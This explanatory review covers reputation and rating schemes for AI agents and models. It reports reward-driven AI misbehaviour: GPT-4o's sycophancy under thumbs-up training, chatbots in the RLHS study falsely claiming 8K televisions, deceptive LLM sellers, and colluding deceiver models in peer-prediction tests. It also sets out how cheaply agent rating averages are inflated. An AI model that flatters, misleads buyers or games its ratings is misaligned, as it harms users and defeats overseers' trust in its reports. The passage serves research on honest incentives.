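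Agents can have more reason to cheat when they keep their existing reputation than when they have to start again. A merchant with 3,000 five-star reviews that cheats one large customer may receive a single bad review, which will hardly change its average. In the numerical results of Gatta and colleagues, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when it forced the agent to restart with almost no reputation than when the agent kept its record with a lower score. A platform that wants to deter fraud should therefore make serious misconduct count for more than one ordinary bad rating.

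Hu and colleagues propose linking each identity cryptographically to the model, instructions, tools and memory behind it, and resetting its reputation when any of them changes. That would expose the cheaper model behind the pyjama shop, but a merchant that corrected a typing error in its instructions might also lose its record. They acknowledge that nobody has settled how large a change should trigger a reset.

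Hu and colleagues' claim that reputation can't work for agents is too strong where an identifiable owner depends on the agent's income. The owner has reason to avoid bad ratings even if the model doesn't, and buyers can avoid a bad merchant whether or not it learns from its ratings. Hu and colleagues accept that holding owners responsible works today, but expect it to fail as agents hire other agents or operate without an owner. Their objection to silent changes of model holds whether or not owners can be held responsible, because buyers can't use ratings earned by one model to avoid a bad merchant that now runs on another.

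### Money at stake

A deposit gives an agent something to lose that it can't recover by taking a new name. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, the agent deposits a fraction of the business it handles and forfeits the deposit if it cheats. If δ is 0.9, as in the earlier case, and tying up the money costs 3% of the deposit each period, their formula implies that the temptation to cheat still rises with reputation when the deposit is 10%, but falls with reputation when it is 20%.

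Larger deposits make extra business less profitable even when nobody cheats, so an honest agent has less reason to invest in the quality that attracts that business. Gatta and colleagues therefore favour the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, held in a form that earns a return or has few other uses.

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested deposits on individual claims in a market where GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented quality. Deception fell and welfare rose when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could win by paying a fee to challenge the claim. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025), in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, reported that staked claims limited deception in an experiment with 250 people and about 5,000 rounds of sales.

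Suppose a good product costs 6 to make, a poor one costs 2, and either sells for 10 if the seller advertises it as good. Honesty earns 4 and lying earns 8. If the seller loses a deposit of 5 whenever a deceived buyer challenges the sale, lying earns 3 when every deceived buyer does so. If only half do, lying earns 5.5 on average, which is again more than honesty earns. In the market of Lei and colleagues, buyers discover the true quality after the purchase and a check settles any dispute. For organic cotton, a deposit would help only if someone could test the fabric for less than the sum at stake.

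Hu and colleagues concede that deposits can also make fake identities expensive, although an owner could still change the model behind an identity after paying the deposit. *Anduin* (2026) aims to provide similar protection without deposits by calculating ratings from payments that agents have already made.

### When researchers write the demand

In Yang and colleagues' simulated marketplace, fixed rules determine how listings and star ratings affect sales. False attributes attract buyers, low ratings drive them away, and misled buyers complain at a set rate. Whether lying is profitable there therefore follows from the numbers the researchers chose, and is little evidence of whether it is profitable in a real shop. But the simulation can measure how a given model responds when lying is or isn't profitable. One such finding is that the penalty failed without the note.

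The script matters because AI buyers may not follow it. GPT-5.1 customers returned to cheap experts who had cheated them, and the car buyers only partly used ratings that clearly separated honest sellers from the fraudster. If shopping agents behave this way, a merchant that drops from five stars to three may keep most of its sales. The lower rating would then neither protect buyers nor give the merchant's owner a reason to intervene.

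A platform can make this part of the script true in practice by ranking low-rated merchants lower in search results, whatever buyers think of star ratings. It has no such control over complaints. In the simulation, some buyers of falsely advertised cotton complain because the researchers programmed them to, but real buyers would first have to discover that the advertising was false.

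## Records from AI systems already rated in use

### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how user ratings contributed to this behaviour.

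OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest increase in the weight given to user ratings can be enough for training to make flattery more likely. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal but 2 points higher on user ratings. If user ratings carry 30% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.1 points higher overall. If they carry 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

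OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The explanation includes no test that removed only the thumbs ratings, so it is unclear how much of the problem those ratings caused.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This was a poor check on sycophancy, because OpenAI measured their reactions partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had just added to the training. A model that has learned to please users will probably please them in a trial too. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway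 because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. By August 2025 it was using a sycophancy score as a reward in training, according to its system card for GPT-5. The average score on its own test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. That is a large improvement, although training can overoptimise a sycophancy score like any other reward.

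### Choosing a model by public vote

Votes can also influence which version of a model a company promotes. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's position on a leaderboard that developers often cite in their announcements.

In April 2025 Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in the arena, and it reached second place. The version Meta released for public download later ranked 32nd. The arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they announced new rules to make results reproducible.

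Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions on the arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before Llama 4's release. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the arena's data, which a developer can use to train a model on what voters like.

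Publishing only the highest score among many versions of a model inflates that score even when the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will appear about 20 points better than it is. On the arena's scale, a model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their contests. New votes after release will correct this error, but they will not correct the ranking of a version that voters prefer for its manner.

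The arena's operators replied that any developer may submit more models, so the arena is not unfair to those that submit fewer. This reasonably answers a complaint about unequal treatment, but it doesn't address whether the winning version is more accurate or only more appealing. The arena also offers rankings that adjust for length and formatting, which can win votes without making an answer more correct.

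### A public registry where agents receive ratings

ChatGPT's users and the arena's voters are people, but AI agents can also rate one another. These ratings are easiest to study on blockchains, ledgers that many computers maintain jointly and anyone can read. The registries that *AgentValve* describes follow the ERC-8004 standard, which went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. The standard is meant to help agents judge strangers without relying on a company that runs the market.

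The owner of an agent first adds it to an identity registry and receives a digital token that represents the agent. The entry can link to a file that describes the agent's services. Anyone with a blockchain account can then post feedback in a second registry, giving a number and up to two labels for what the number measures. The software stops an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it with their own accounts, but does not otherwise check who the reviewer is. The standard also provides for a third registry, in which independent checkers would confirm that an agent had done its work, but nobody had put it into operation on the main networks by May 2026.

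For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains, from the launch on each until 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Share with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
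| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a file, and 49,187 agents, nearly all on BSC, shared a single description of a trading agent. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents were doing business.

### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

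The registry met none of the four conditions that Xiong and colleagues set for a buyer to trust an agent's average rating. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few dishonest reviewers must not be able to move the average at will. Each rating must come from a real interaction between reviewer and agent. Manipulating the average must cost more than the manipulator can gain.

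The ratings had no common scale because the registry accepts almost any number. Scores out of 5 appeared alongside scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers, response times and revenue in dollars. Even ratings with the same label, "review", mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. An agent with one score of 4 out of 5 and another of 86 out of 100 would have an average of 45, which reflects neither score. The standard's designers allowed this variety so that developers could record many kinds of information, but it leaves buyers without a single rating to compare.

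Ratings also differed between blockchains. Among 159 agents with scores on both BSC and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05, so a buyer on Base could learn almost nothing from an agent's score on BSC. Reviewers on the two networks used different labels, so the low correlation doesn't prove that either set of scores was wrong.

A plain average is also very easy to move when ratings have no upper or lower limit. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero. A buyer's software could ignore ratings outside the range from 0 to 100, but an attacker could still add several perfect scores.

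Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and an attacker adds *k* ratings at the maximum, $v_{\max}$. The new average is

$$\frac{nm + k\,v_{\max}}{n+k}$$

For this to reach a target τ, the attacker needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(\tau-m)}{v_{\max}-\tau} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If an agent has eight ratings that average 85, the attacker needs 8 × 5 / 10 = 4 scores of 100 to bring the average to 90. With 800 ratings at the same average, it would take 400. A target of 95 would take 16 scores for the agent with eight ratings, because each perfect score is only 5 points above the target.

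Large numbers of honest ratings therefore make an agent's average harder to manipulate, but few agents had them. The average rated agent had between 2.0 and 6.8 ratings, depending on the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that the median agent needed one more perfect score to reach an average of 90, counting only ratings that appeared to be out of 100. They recommend replacing the average with a more robust measure, such as the median. If all eight ratings in the example were exactly 85, it would take eight perfect scores to raise the median to at least 90, compared with four to raise the average to 90.

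Posting a rating costs only the network's transaction fee. The median cost of moving a score to 90 was therefore the price of one rating, or $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The four ratings in the example would cost about $0.22 on Ethereum and $0.01 on Base.

Xiong and colleagues traced payments to agents on Base to compare these costs with the money at stake. The median agent with a traceable payment had received 70 cents in total, about 259 times the cost of a rating. But past income is only a rough guide to what an agent would earn with a better score. The researchers did not test whether buyers chose agents by their scores, so the manipulation may have been cheap partly because the scores were worth little.

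### Feedback without evidence of a deal

On each of the three blockchains, between 98.7% and 100% of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent the kind of payment that the agents' usual payment system relies on, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings there. This test was generous because it counted payments to anyone, not just to the agent under review.

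A rating without supporting evidence isn't necessarily fake. Common labels such as "reachable" and "contractrisk" suggest that some reviewers were automated services that checked whether an agent was online or looked risky. Such a check can be useful and honest even if the service never hired the agent, but it isn't a peer rating from a customer and can't show whether the agent kept its promises.

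ERC-8004's designers did not intend buyers to rely on the plain average, which they warn in the specification is vulnerable to Sybil identities. Anyone who requests a summary must name the reviewers whose ratings should count. Buyers who already know some honest reviewers can do this. For everyone else, the designers expected other companies to develop ways of rating the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these did not yet exist.

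### Who wrote the ratings

An owner can easily evade the ban on rating its own agent by opening another account. Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful rating formula can prevent this if it treats all accounts alike, as a plain average does.

To estimate how common such accounts were, Xiong and colleagues looked for the account that first sent money to each reviewer. A new account needs money to pay transaction fees, so someone who opens a hundred accounts usually has to fund them all. The researchers traced these first payments, sometimes through several accounts, and flagged reviewers whose funding came from the same source.

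| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median effect of flagged ratings on the other affected agents' scores | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

The last row covers only agents that also had ratings from other reviewers. On Ethereum, flagged ratings typically raised these agents' scores, as self-promotion would. Among rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had flagged ratings, which raised scores by a median of 15.9 points. One group of nine accounts posted 90 ratings on three agents, and 89% of those ratings were 100.

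On BSC, flagged ratings usually lowered scores, but this may not have been sabotage. The largest group, 20 accounts, posted 21,863 ratings on 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. An automatic routine that gives most agents a 70 will lower the score of any agent that other reviewers rated higher, even if the person running the routine intends no harm.

Flagged reviewers on Base seem to have cared little about which agents they rated. They had rated 98.5% of the rated agents that lacked a link to a description file, and buyers had little reason to hire agents without one. In a related analysis, the researchers found 80 accounts that one operator had funded through the same program. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no transactions after that. The operator may have wanted to make the network look busy or to qualify for a reward for activity,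 but the ledger does not record motives.

Shared funding is evidence that the same people or companies controlled the accounts, not that AI agents had learned to cheat. A short script can post ten perfect scores without a language model. Even when a language model did write a rating, its owner may have told it which score to give. The study is strong evidence that people will manipulate a cheap, open rating system for agents, but it does not show what agents trained on those ratings would do.

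The method can also flag innocent reviewers. People may appear connected because they withdrew their first currency from the same exchange or because the same platform pays their fees. Coincidence is unlikely in the largest groups, where the patterns are rigid, but the percentages in the table are better read as estimates of shared funding than as counts of fake reviewers.

Reviewers can currently write anything in the payment field, so requiring proof of payment would help only if the registry checked it. Of the ratings on Base that cited a payment, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence.

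### Karma on Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides a record of agents rating one another's writing. Agents publish posts, comment on them and vote them up or down, much as people do on Reddit, while people are only supposed to watch. An agent's karma is a running total of the approval all its writing has received. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta later bought the site.

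Agents usually join through OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's computer and lets a language model carry out tasks. At regular intervals, OpenClaw fetches a checklist from Moltbook's website and has the model follow it, for instance by reading recent posts and perhaps commenting. Agents earn no money from karma on the site, so they have less incentive to seek it than merchants have to seek stars.

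*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. More than half of the posts and 97.3% of the comments had no upvotes. The most successful 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. Posts received one downvote for every 163 upvotes, making criticism even scarcer than on eBay.

Concentration may have been greater at the beginning. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of upvotes. Karma was even more unequal than upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues give its Gini coefficient as 0.935 in one place and 0.966 in another. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one agent has everything.

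Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that better posts from a few agents don't explain the very unequal votes, because votes had almost no correlation with a post's length or with whether it contained links. Those are crude measures of quality, and a short post can deserve more votes than a long one. Their stronger evidence is that karma often did not match agents' activity. The agent with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts, and no post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes. They conclude that karma of this kind came from outside the normal voting process.

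The Decoder reports that researchers also found a fault in the voting software that let a new vote cancel earlier upvotes. Estimates of the correlation between karma and followers differ between samples. Ting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 in 3,050 posts and took it as a sign that agents follow trustworthy peers, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 0.001 in a much larger collection. Even if the higher figure is right, agents with high karma may gain followers because more agents see their posts.

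### Whether agents chased karma

If agents were optimising for karma, their behaviour should change after a popular post. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found what looks like such a change. Agents, especially those with high karma, tended to post more after their most upvoted post than before it, and their later posts had less in common with the interests in their profiles.

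Neither finding shows that the votes caused the change. If an agent's most popular post fell at a random point in its history, just under half of its posts would follow it. But attention was easier to get when the site was new. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in the week after Moltbook told agents to visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours, posts multiplied and the share that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. An agent's most popular post would therefore tend to come early, with most of its posts still to come, even if the agent never looked at the votes. Agents also drifted away from their profiles during an ordinary first week on the site.

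Li, Li and Zhou (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They found that agents did not adapt their writing to the community's feedback, and attributed the direction of the agents' posts to the underlying model or its initial instructions. Both sets of results can be right, since an agent may post more often without changing its subject or style. Together they provide little evidence that agents learned to write whatever would earn upvotes.

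Changes to Moltbook's checklist had much clearer effects than votes did. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the site to date six changes, then compared the agents' behaviour before and after each. A revision around 1 March added advice against posting just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. The same revision included an instruction to upvote anything the agents genuinely enjoyed, but the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%, and the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly.

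Zerhoudi and colleagues take this as evidence that agents follow an explicit step in a checklist but ignore general advice. The drop in posting supports this better than the votes do, because the change in votes was tiny and they had only four days of data after the revision. Still, an agent's upvotes clearly depend on what the other agents' instructions say about voting, so a low score may mean only that nobody told those agents to vote.

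### Manipulation on Moltbook

Some accounts openly tried to collect votes. *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, by Spinner and Illingworth, gives the example of an account called SelfOrigin, which predicted that its post would become the top post and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting it. The post displayed 26,729 upvotes, more than three times the highest count in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues, perhaps because Moltbook later removed the post or corrected its votes. The votes might mean that agents are easily persuaded to upvote, but a person with a script could also have cast many of them.

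In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found 118 identical posts from other accounts with the slogan "Karma for Karma", an open invitation to exchange inflated ratings. Li classed the posts as spam and did not report whether any agent accepted the offer, so they are evidence of attempted rating collusion but not of its success.

Accounts also competed for attention by posting in bulk. In the first days, four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, almost entirely on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. They mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment would be easy to see. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5%. Li attributes the comments to a single human operator, though the accounts' varied writing could also mean several people were involved. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes two further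 spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute.

### How far people were behind it

Researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could access Moltbook's database. According to Li's summary of their work, about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 agents per person. The same flaw let anyone post as any agent. Even agents that ran unsupervised followed personalities and rules that their owners had written.

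Li tried to measure human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that OpenClaw wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, but a person who prompts it whenever they like will make the intervals uneven. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average. For example, intervals that average four hours with a standard deviation of half an hour give 0.125. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5, 54.8% were above 1 and 29.9% were in between.

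These percentages are rough because uneven timing has other causes. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts had irregular timing, but many acted in bursts with less than a second between actions, which suggests a script rather than a person typing. A person can have just as much control over a script, but Li's measure can't distinguish it from a language model that works in batches.

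Li tested the method mainly against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to log their agents in again. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that people returned first. Over the first few days, however, an unusually high share of accounts, 47.9%, had regular timing. Li attributes the first result to scheduled agents having to wait for their owners to log them in, but attributes the second to agents not needing to wait. These explanations conflict, so the shutdown supports the method less than it first appears to.

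People's involvement limits what we can learn from Moltbook about agents that seek high ratings. The accounts behind the "Karma for Karma" posts were all in Li's most irregular group, and the comment flood looked like the work of someone running a script. As on the ERC-8004 registries, people using agent accounts seem to have been responsible for the clearest cases of manipulation, and the records contain no clear case of an agent manipulating its ratings on its own initiative.

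## Tests of rating schemes meant to reward honesty

On the ERC-8004 registries, writing an honest rating earned nothing and writing a false one cost only a few cents. A platform could pay raters for accuracy, but it usually has no independent record to check their ratings against. Hiding reviews until both sides have written theirs removes one reason to lie but doesn't give raters a reason to be honest. Peer prediction is meant to provide one by comparing raters' reports with one another.

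### Paying raters to predict one another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) proposed paying each buyer according to how well their report predicts a later buyer's report. They developed the idea in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004). Buyers only report what they saw, and the platform uses each report to calculate what others should be expected to report.

Suppose a pair of pyjamas is equally likely to be well or badly made, and each buyer's impression is right 80% of the time. If one buyer has a good impression, the chance that another does too is

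$$0.8\times 0.8 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.68$$

because either both are right about good pyjamas or both are wrong about bad ones. The platform therefore treats a report of "good" as a 68% forecast that the other buyer will also report "good". Under the logarithmic score, the buyer earns the natural logarithm of the probability that this forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. That is −0.39 if the two reports match and −1.14 if they don't. The platform can add a fixed sum to every score so that nobody has to pay.

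If the other buyers are honest, an honest report matches 68% of the time and earns −0.63 on average, while a false report matches 32% of the time and earns −0.90. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means no buyer can gain by changing their own report while the others stay honest.

The scheme can also pay buyers for the effort of inspecting goods. A buyer who writes "good" without looking earns −0.76 on average, only 0.14 less than one who inspects the pyjamas. If an inspection takes a dollar's worth of trouble, the platform must multiply all the scores by more than seven to make it worthwhile. To balance the budget, Miller and colleagues would charge each payment to someone whose report does not affect it, so that nobody can reduce their bill by changing their report.

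The scheme's weakness is that buyers earn even more when nobody reports anything useful. If every buyer always says "good", all the reports match and each buyer earns −0.39. Buyers need not agree on this in advance, because once more than 26% of them always say "good", a buyer with a bad impression also earns more by saying "good", unless the platform changes the scores.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) found a similar drift in a simpler scheme that pays raters whenever they agree. The raters have finely graded impressions but only two possible reports, so each needs a cut-off for choosing between them. In typical cases, any honest-looking cut-off is unstable. If the others become slightly more lenient, each rater does best by becoming even more lenient, and the drift continues until everyone gives the same report.

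Peer prediction also requires buyers' impressions to be related. If buyers can only guess whether cotton is organic, their impressions match half the time, and honest and false reports both earn −0.69. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a failed attempt to elicit honest grades that had the same flaw. The scheme scored each grader against a quantity unrelated to what that grader had seen, so honesty could not raise the score.

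Peer prediction can discourage careless or insincere ratings, but it doesn't correct sincere ratings from misled buyers. If a merchant's warm assurances convince most buyers that ordinary cotton is organic, the scheme rewards those buyers for saying so.

### Making honesty pay more than collusion

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, showed that a slight modification can generally make the honest equilibrium score higher than any other when there are two possible impressions. To see how a change could help, suppose the platform deducts 0.5 from a buyer's score whenever all the other buyers' reports are identical. A buyer can't affect this deduction, so it doesn't change their best report. With ten buyers, honest ones would average −0.69, while buyers who all said "good" would average −0.89.

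A single party that controls all ten accounts could still get around this by having one account say "bad", which would spare the other nine the deduction. The ten accounts would then average −0.59, more than honest buyers earn. The dissenting account would do badly, but its owner cares only about the total.

The original scheme also requires the platform to know how buyers' impressions are related (the 0.68 in the example). Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, designed a scheme that doesn't need this knowledge. Honesty earns a higher reward under their scheme than any other strategy that all raters could share in equilibrium, except swapping the labels. If everyone writes "bad" for good pyjamas and "good" for bad ones, their reports agree exactly as often as honest reports would. They also proved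 that no scheme in a large class can reward honesty strictly more than this swap. Human buyers would need unusual coordination to swap the labels, but agents that share instructions could do it easily.

Another approach, described in Prelec (2004), *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, has each person give an answer and predict how others will answer, then rewards answers that are more common than predicted. Suppose raters predict that 10% will say "bad" but 20% do. With a logarithmic score, "bad" scores ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, while "good" scores ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. An honest critic can therefore do well despite being in the minority. If everyone says "good" and predicts that everyone else will, the answer is exactly as common as predicted and scores zero. The method requires a second question for every rater and enough answers to compare.

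### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to score language models' answers without knowing which answers were right. One model's answer, the source, serves as a clue to another model's answer, the target. A third model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the target before and after reading the source. The source earns

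$$\log \Pr(\text{target}\mid\text{source}) - \log \Pr(\text{target})$$

If reading the source raises the expert's estimate from 10% to 30%, the source scores 1.10. If a misleading source lowers the estimate from 10% to 5%, it scores -0.69. Every model takes a turn as source and as target. The expert only has to predict text, so it doesn't need access to the right answer.

Subtracting the earlier estimate also removes the reward for empty agreement. In the pyjama example, honest reports would earn 0.07 on average. If everyone always said "good" and the expert knew this, the source's report would give the expert no information and earn zero. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher expected reward, if all the models and experts share prior beliefs. Honesty remains approximately an equilibrium when those beliefs differ, as long as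 the pool is large and varied enough.

The training experiment first made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. The model was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers, each pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. The expert was SmolLM-135M, about one sixtieth the size of the model it was scoring. This training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary model rater, even one with 7 billion parameters.

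A small expert was an advantage because a weak expert relies heavily on the source, which makes the difference between a helpful and a misleading source larger. An expert that can almost solve a problem gains little from the source. The table shows how the scores correlated with correctness for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Ordinary model rater |
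|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a graded score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so how the correlations compare matters more than their absolute values. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, peer prediction favoured wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on a small set of questions with known answers, so the method still needs some ground truth in practice.

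The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also depended on the subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Shared misconceptions could contribute to this pattern, since model raters' errors are correlated.

Qiu and colleagues state that their theorems cover deception by one participant at a time, not collusion. In a first test of collusion, they ran four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told some of them to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M as the expert, the honest copies still outscored two deceivers, and the results against three were mixed. The deceivers were not rewarded for coordinating, so real colluders might do better.

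The training experiment is also a limited test of how well the scores resist exploitation, because the researchers collected the answer pairs in advance and the model could not try new answers, see their scores and search for weaknesses. The method looks promising where a strong agent can exploit a weak judge, but it is of little use for claims about organic cotton, because no other merchant has independent information about that product. It takes 20–80 hours of processor time for a run of 37,000 questions, compared with 10–30 for an ordinary model rater.

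### Ratings that cannot help the rater

Paying for accurate ratings may not be enough when merchants compete for a place among a platform's featured sellers, because each can gain by giving its rivals low ratings. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) looked for selection rules under which an agent's ratings of others cannot affect its own chance of being selected. In their model, each agent approves of some of the others, and the platform wants to select a fixed number of agents with as many approvals as possible.

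They proved that no rule without randomness can do this acceptably. Suppose two merchants, A and B, approve of each other and compete for one place, which the rule gives to A. If B withdraws its approval, B becomes the only merchant with any approvals. Giving B the place would reward the withdrawal, so the rule must still choose A, which now has none. The same kind of failure occurs with any number of places, unless there is a place for everyone.

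Their solution is to divide the agents into random groups and ignore ratings within each group. Suppose four merchants compete for two places, with A and B in one group and C and D in the other. The platform chooses between A and B using only the approvals of C and D, and between C and D using only those of A and B. The ratings A gives can decide whether C or D gets a place, but they can't help A. The drawback is that if C and D are the two best merchants, one of them misses out on a place.

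With two groups, the selected agents have on average at least a quarter as many approvals as the best possible selection. The worst case is a market with one place and a single approval. That approval counts only if the draw puts the rater and ratee in different groups, which happens half the time, and the place goes to the ratee's group half the time. With many places to fill, using more groups brings the result close to the best possible.

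The rule removes a motive for marking down rivals, but gives agents no reason to rate carefully. It also works only if each agent cares solely about its own selection. The pyjama merchant and its cloth supplier can still approve of each other whenever the draw separates them. Alon and colleagues proved that a rule that protects against even two cooperating agents can hardly choose well. If a platform has 10 places for 1,000 agents, such a rule can guarantee only about 1% of the approvals of the best selection, the same as choosing at random.

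Forming such pairs may also be getting easier. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models collusion between strangers in scientific peer review, where reviewers can now recruit partners openly. Writing a favourable review that other reviewers would believe used to be the hard step, and language models make it easy. Margalit and colleagues suggest using random groups or peer prediction if developers begin training models to climb peer-rated leaderboards.

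### Rating after the consequences are known

A buyer who believes a false promise can sincerely give it five stars. Changing the rater's incentives does not help with this, but asking for the rating later might. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* by training chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper and chose the better of two conversations.

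In ordinary training, the simulated shopper rated the conversations before learning how the purchase turned out. As training continued, satisfaction rose while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot learned to say that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. In the researchers' alternative, called hindsight simulation, the shopper learned whether the chosen product met their requirements before giving a rating. Chatbots trained this way improved on both measures, and one truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

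The researchers then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people. A purchase scored −1 if the product didn't meet the person's requirement and up to 1 if it did, with the cheapest suitable product scoring highest. Buying nothing scored 0. The regret rate reflects how often buyers chose to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
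| Rating just after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, so a platform relying on them would not have noticed that one was misleading customers. Participants had assigned requirements and did not spend their own money, so the size of the effect in a real shop is uncertain. Hindsight training also had a modest benefit on other tasks, raising the average score for avoiding false statements on a separate benchmark from 0.44 to 0.50, while ordinary training lowered it to 0.43.

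In a real market, late ratings, like complaints, reveal only the problems that buyers eventually discover. A developer running a simulation could use the cotton's certificate to show the simulated buyer that the cotton was not organic, and so penalise a lie that no real buyer would detect.

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator can help even if it makes mistakes, as long as it isn't shown what the chatbot said. The chatbot's claims then cannot lead the simulator to predict a happy outcome. A consistent mistake could still do harm. If the simulator always treated expensive cotton as organic, training would reward chatbots for calling it organic.

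Hindsight is the most direct of these remedies for sycophancy, but it does nothing about traded ratings.

### Making fake raters expensive

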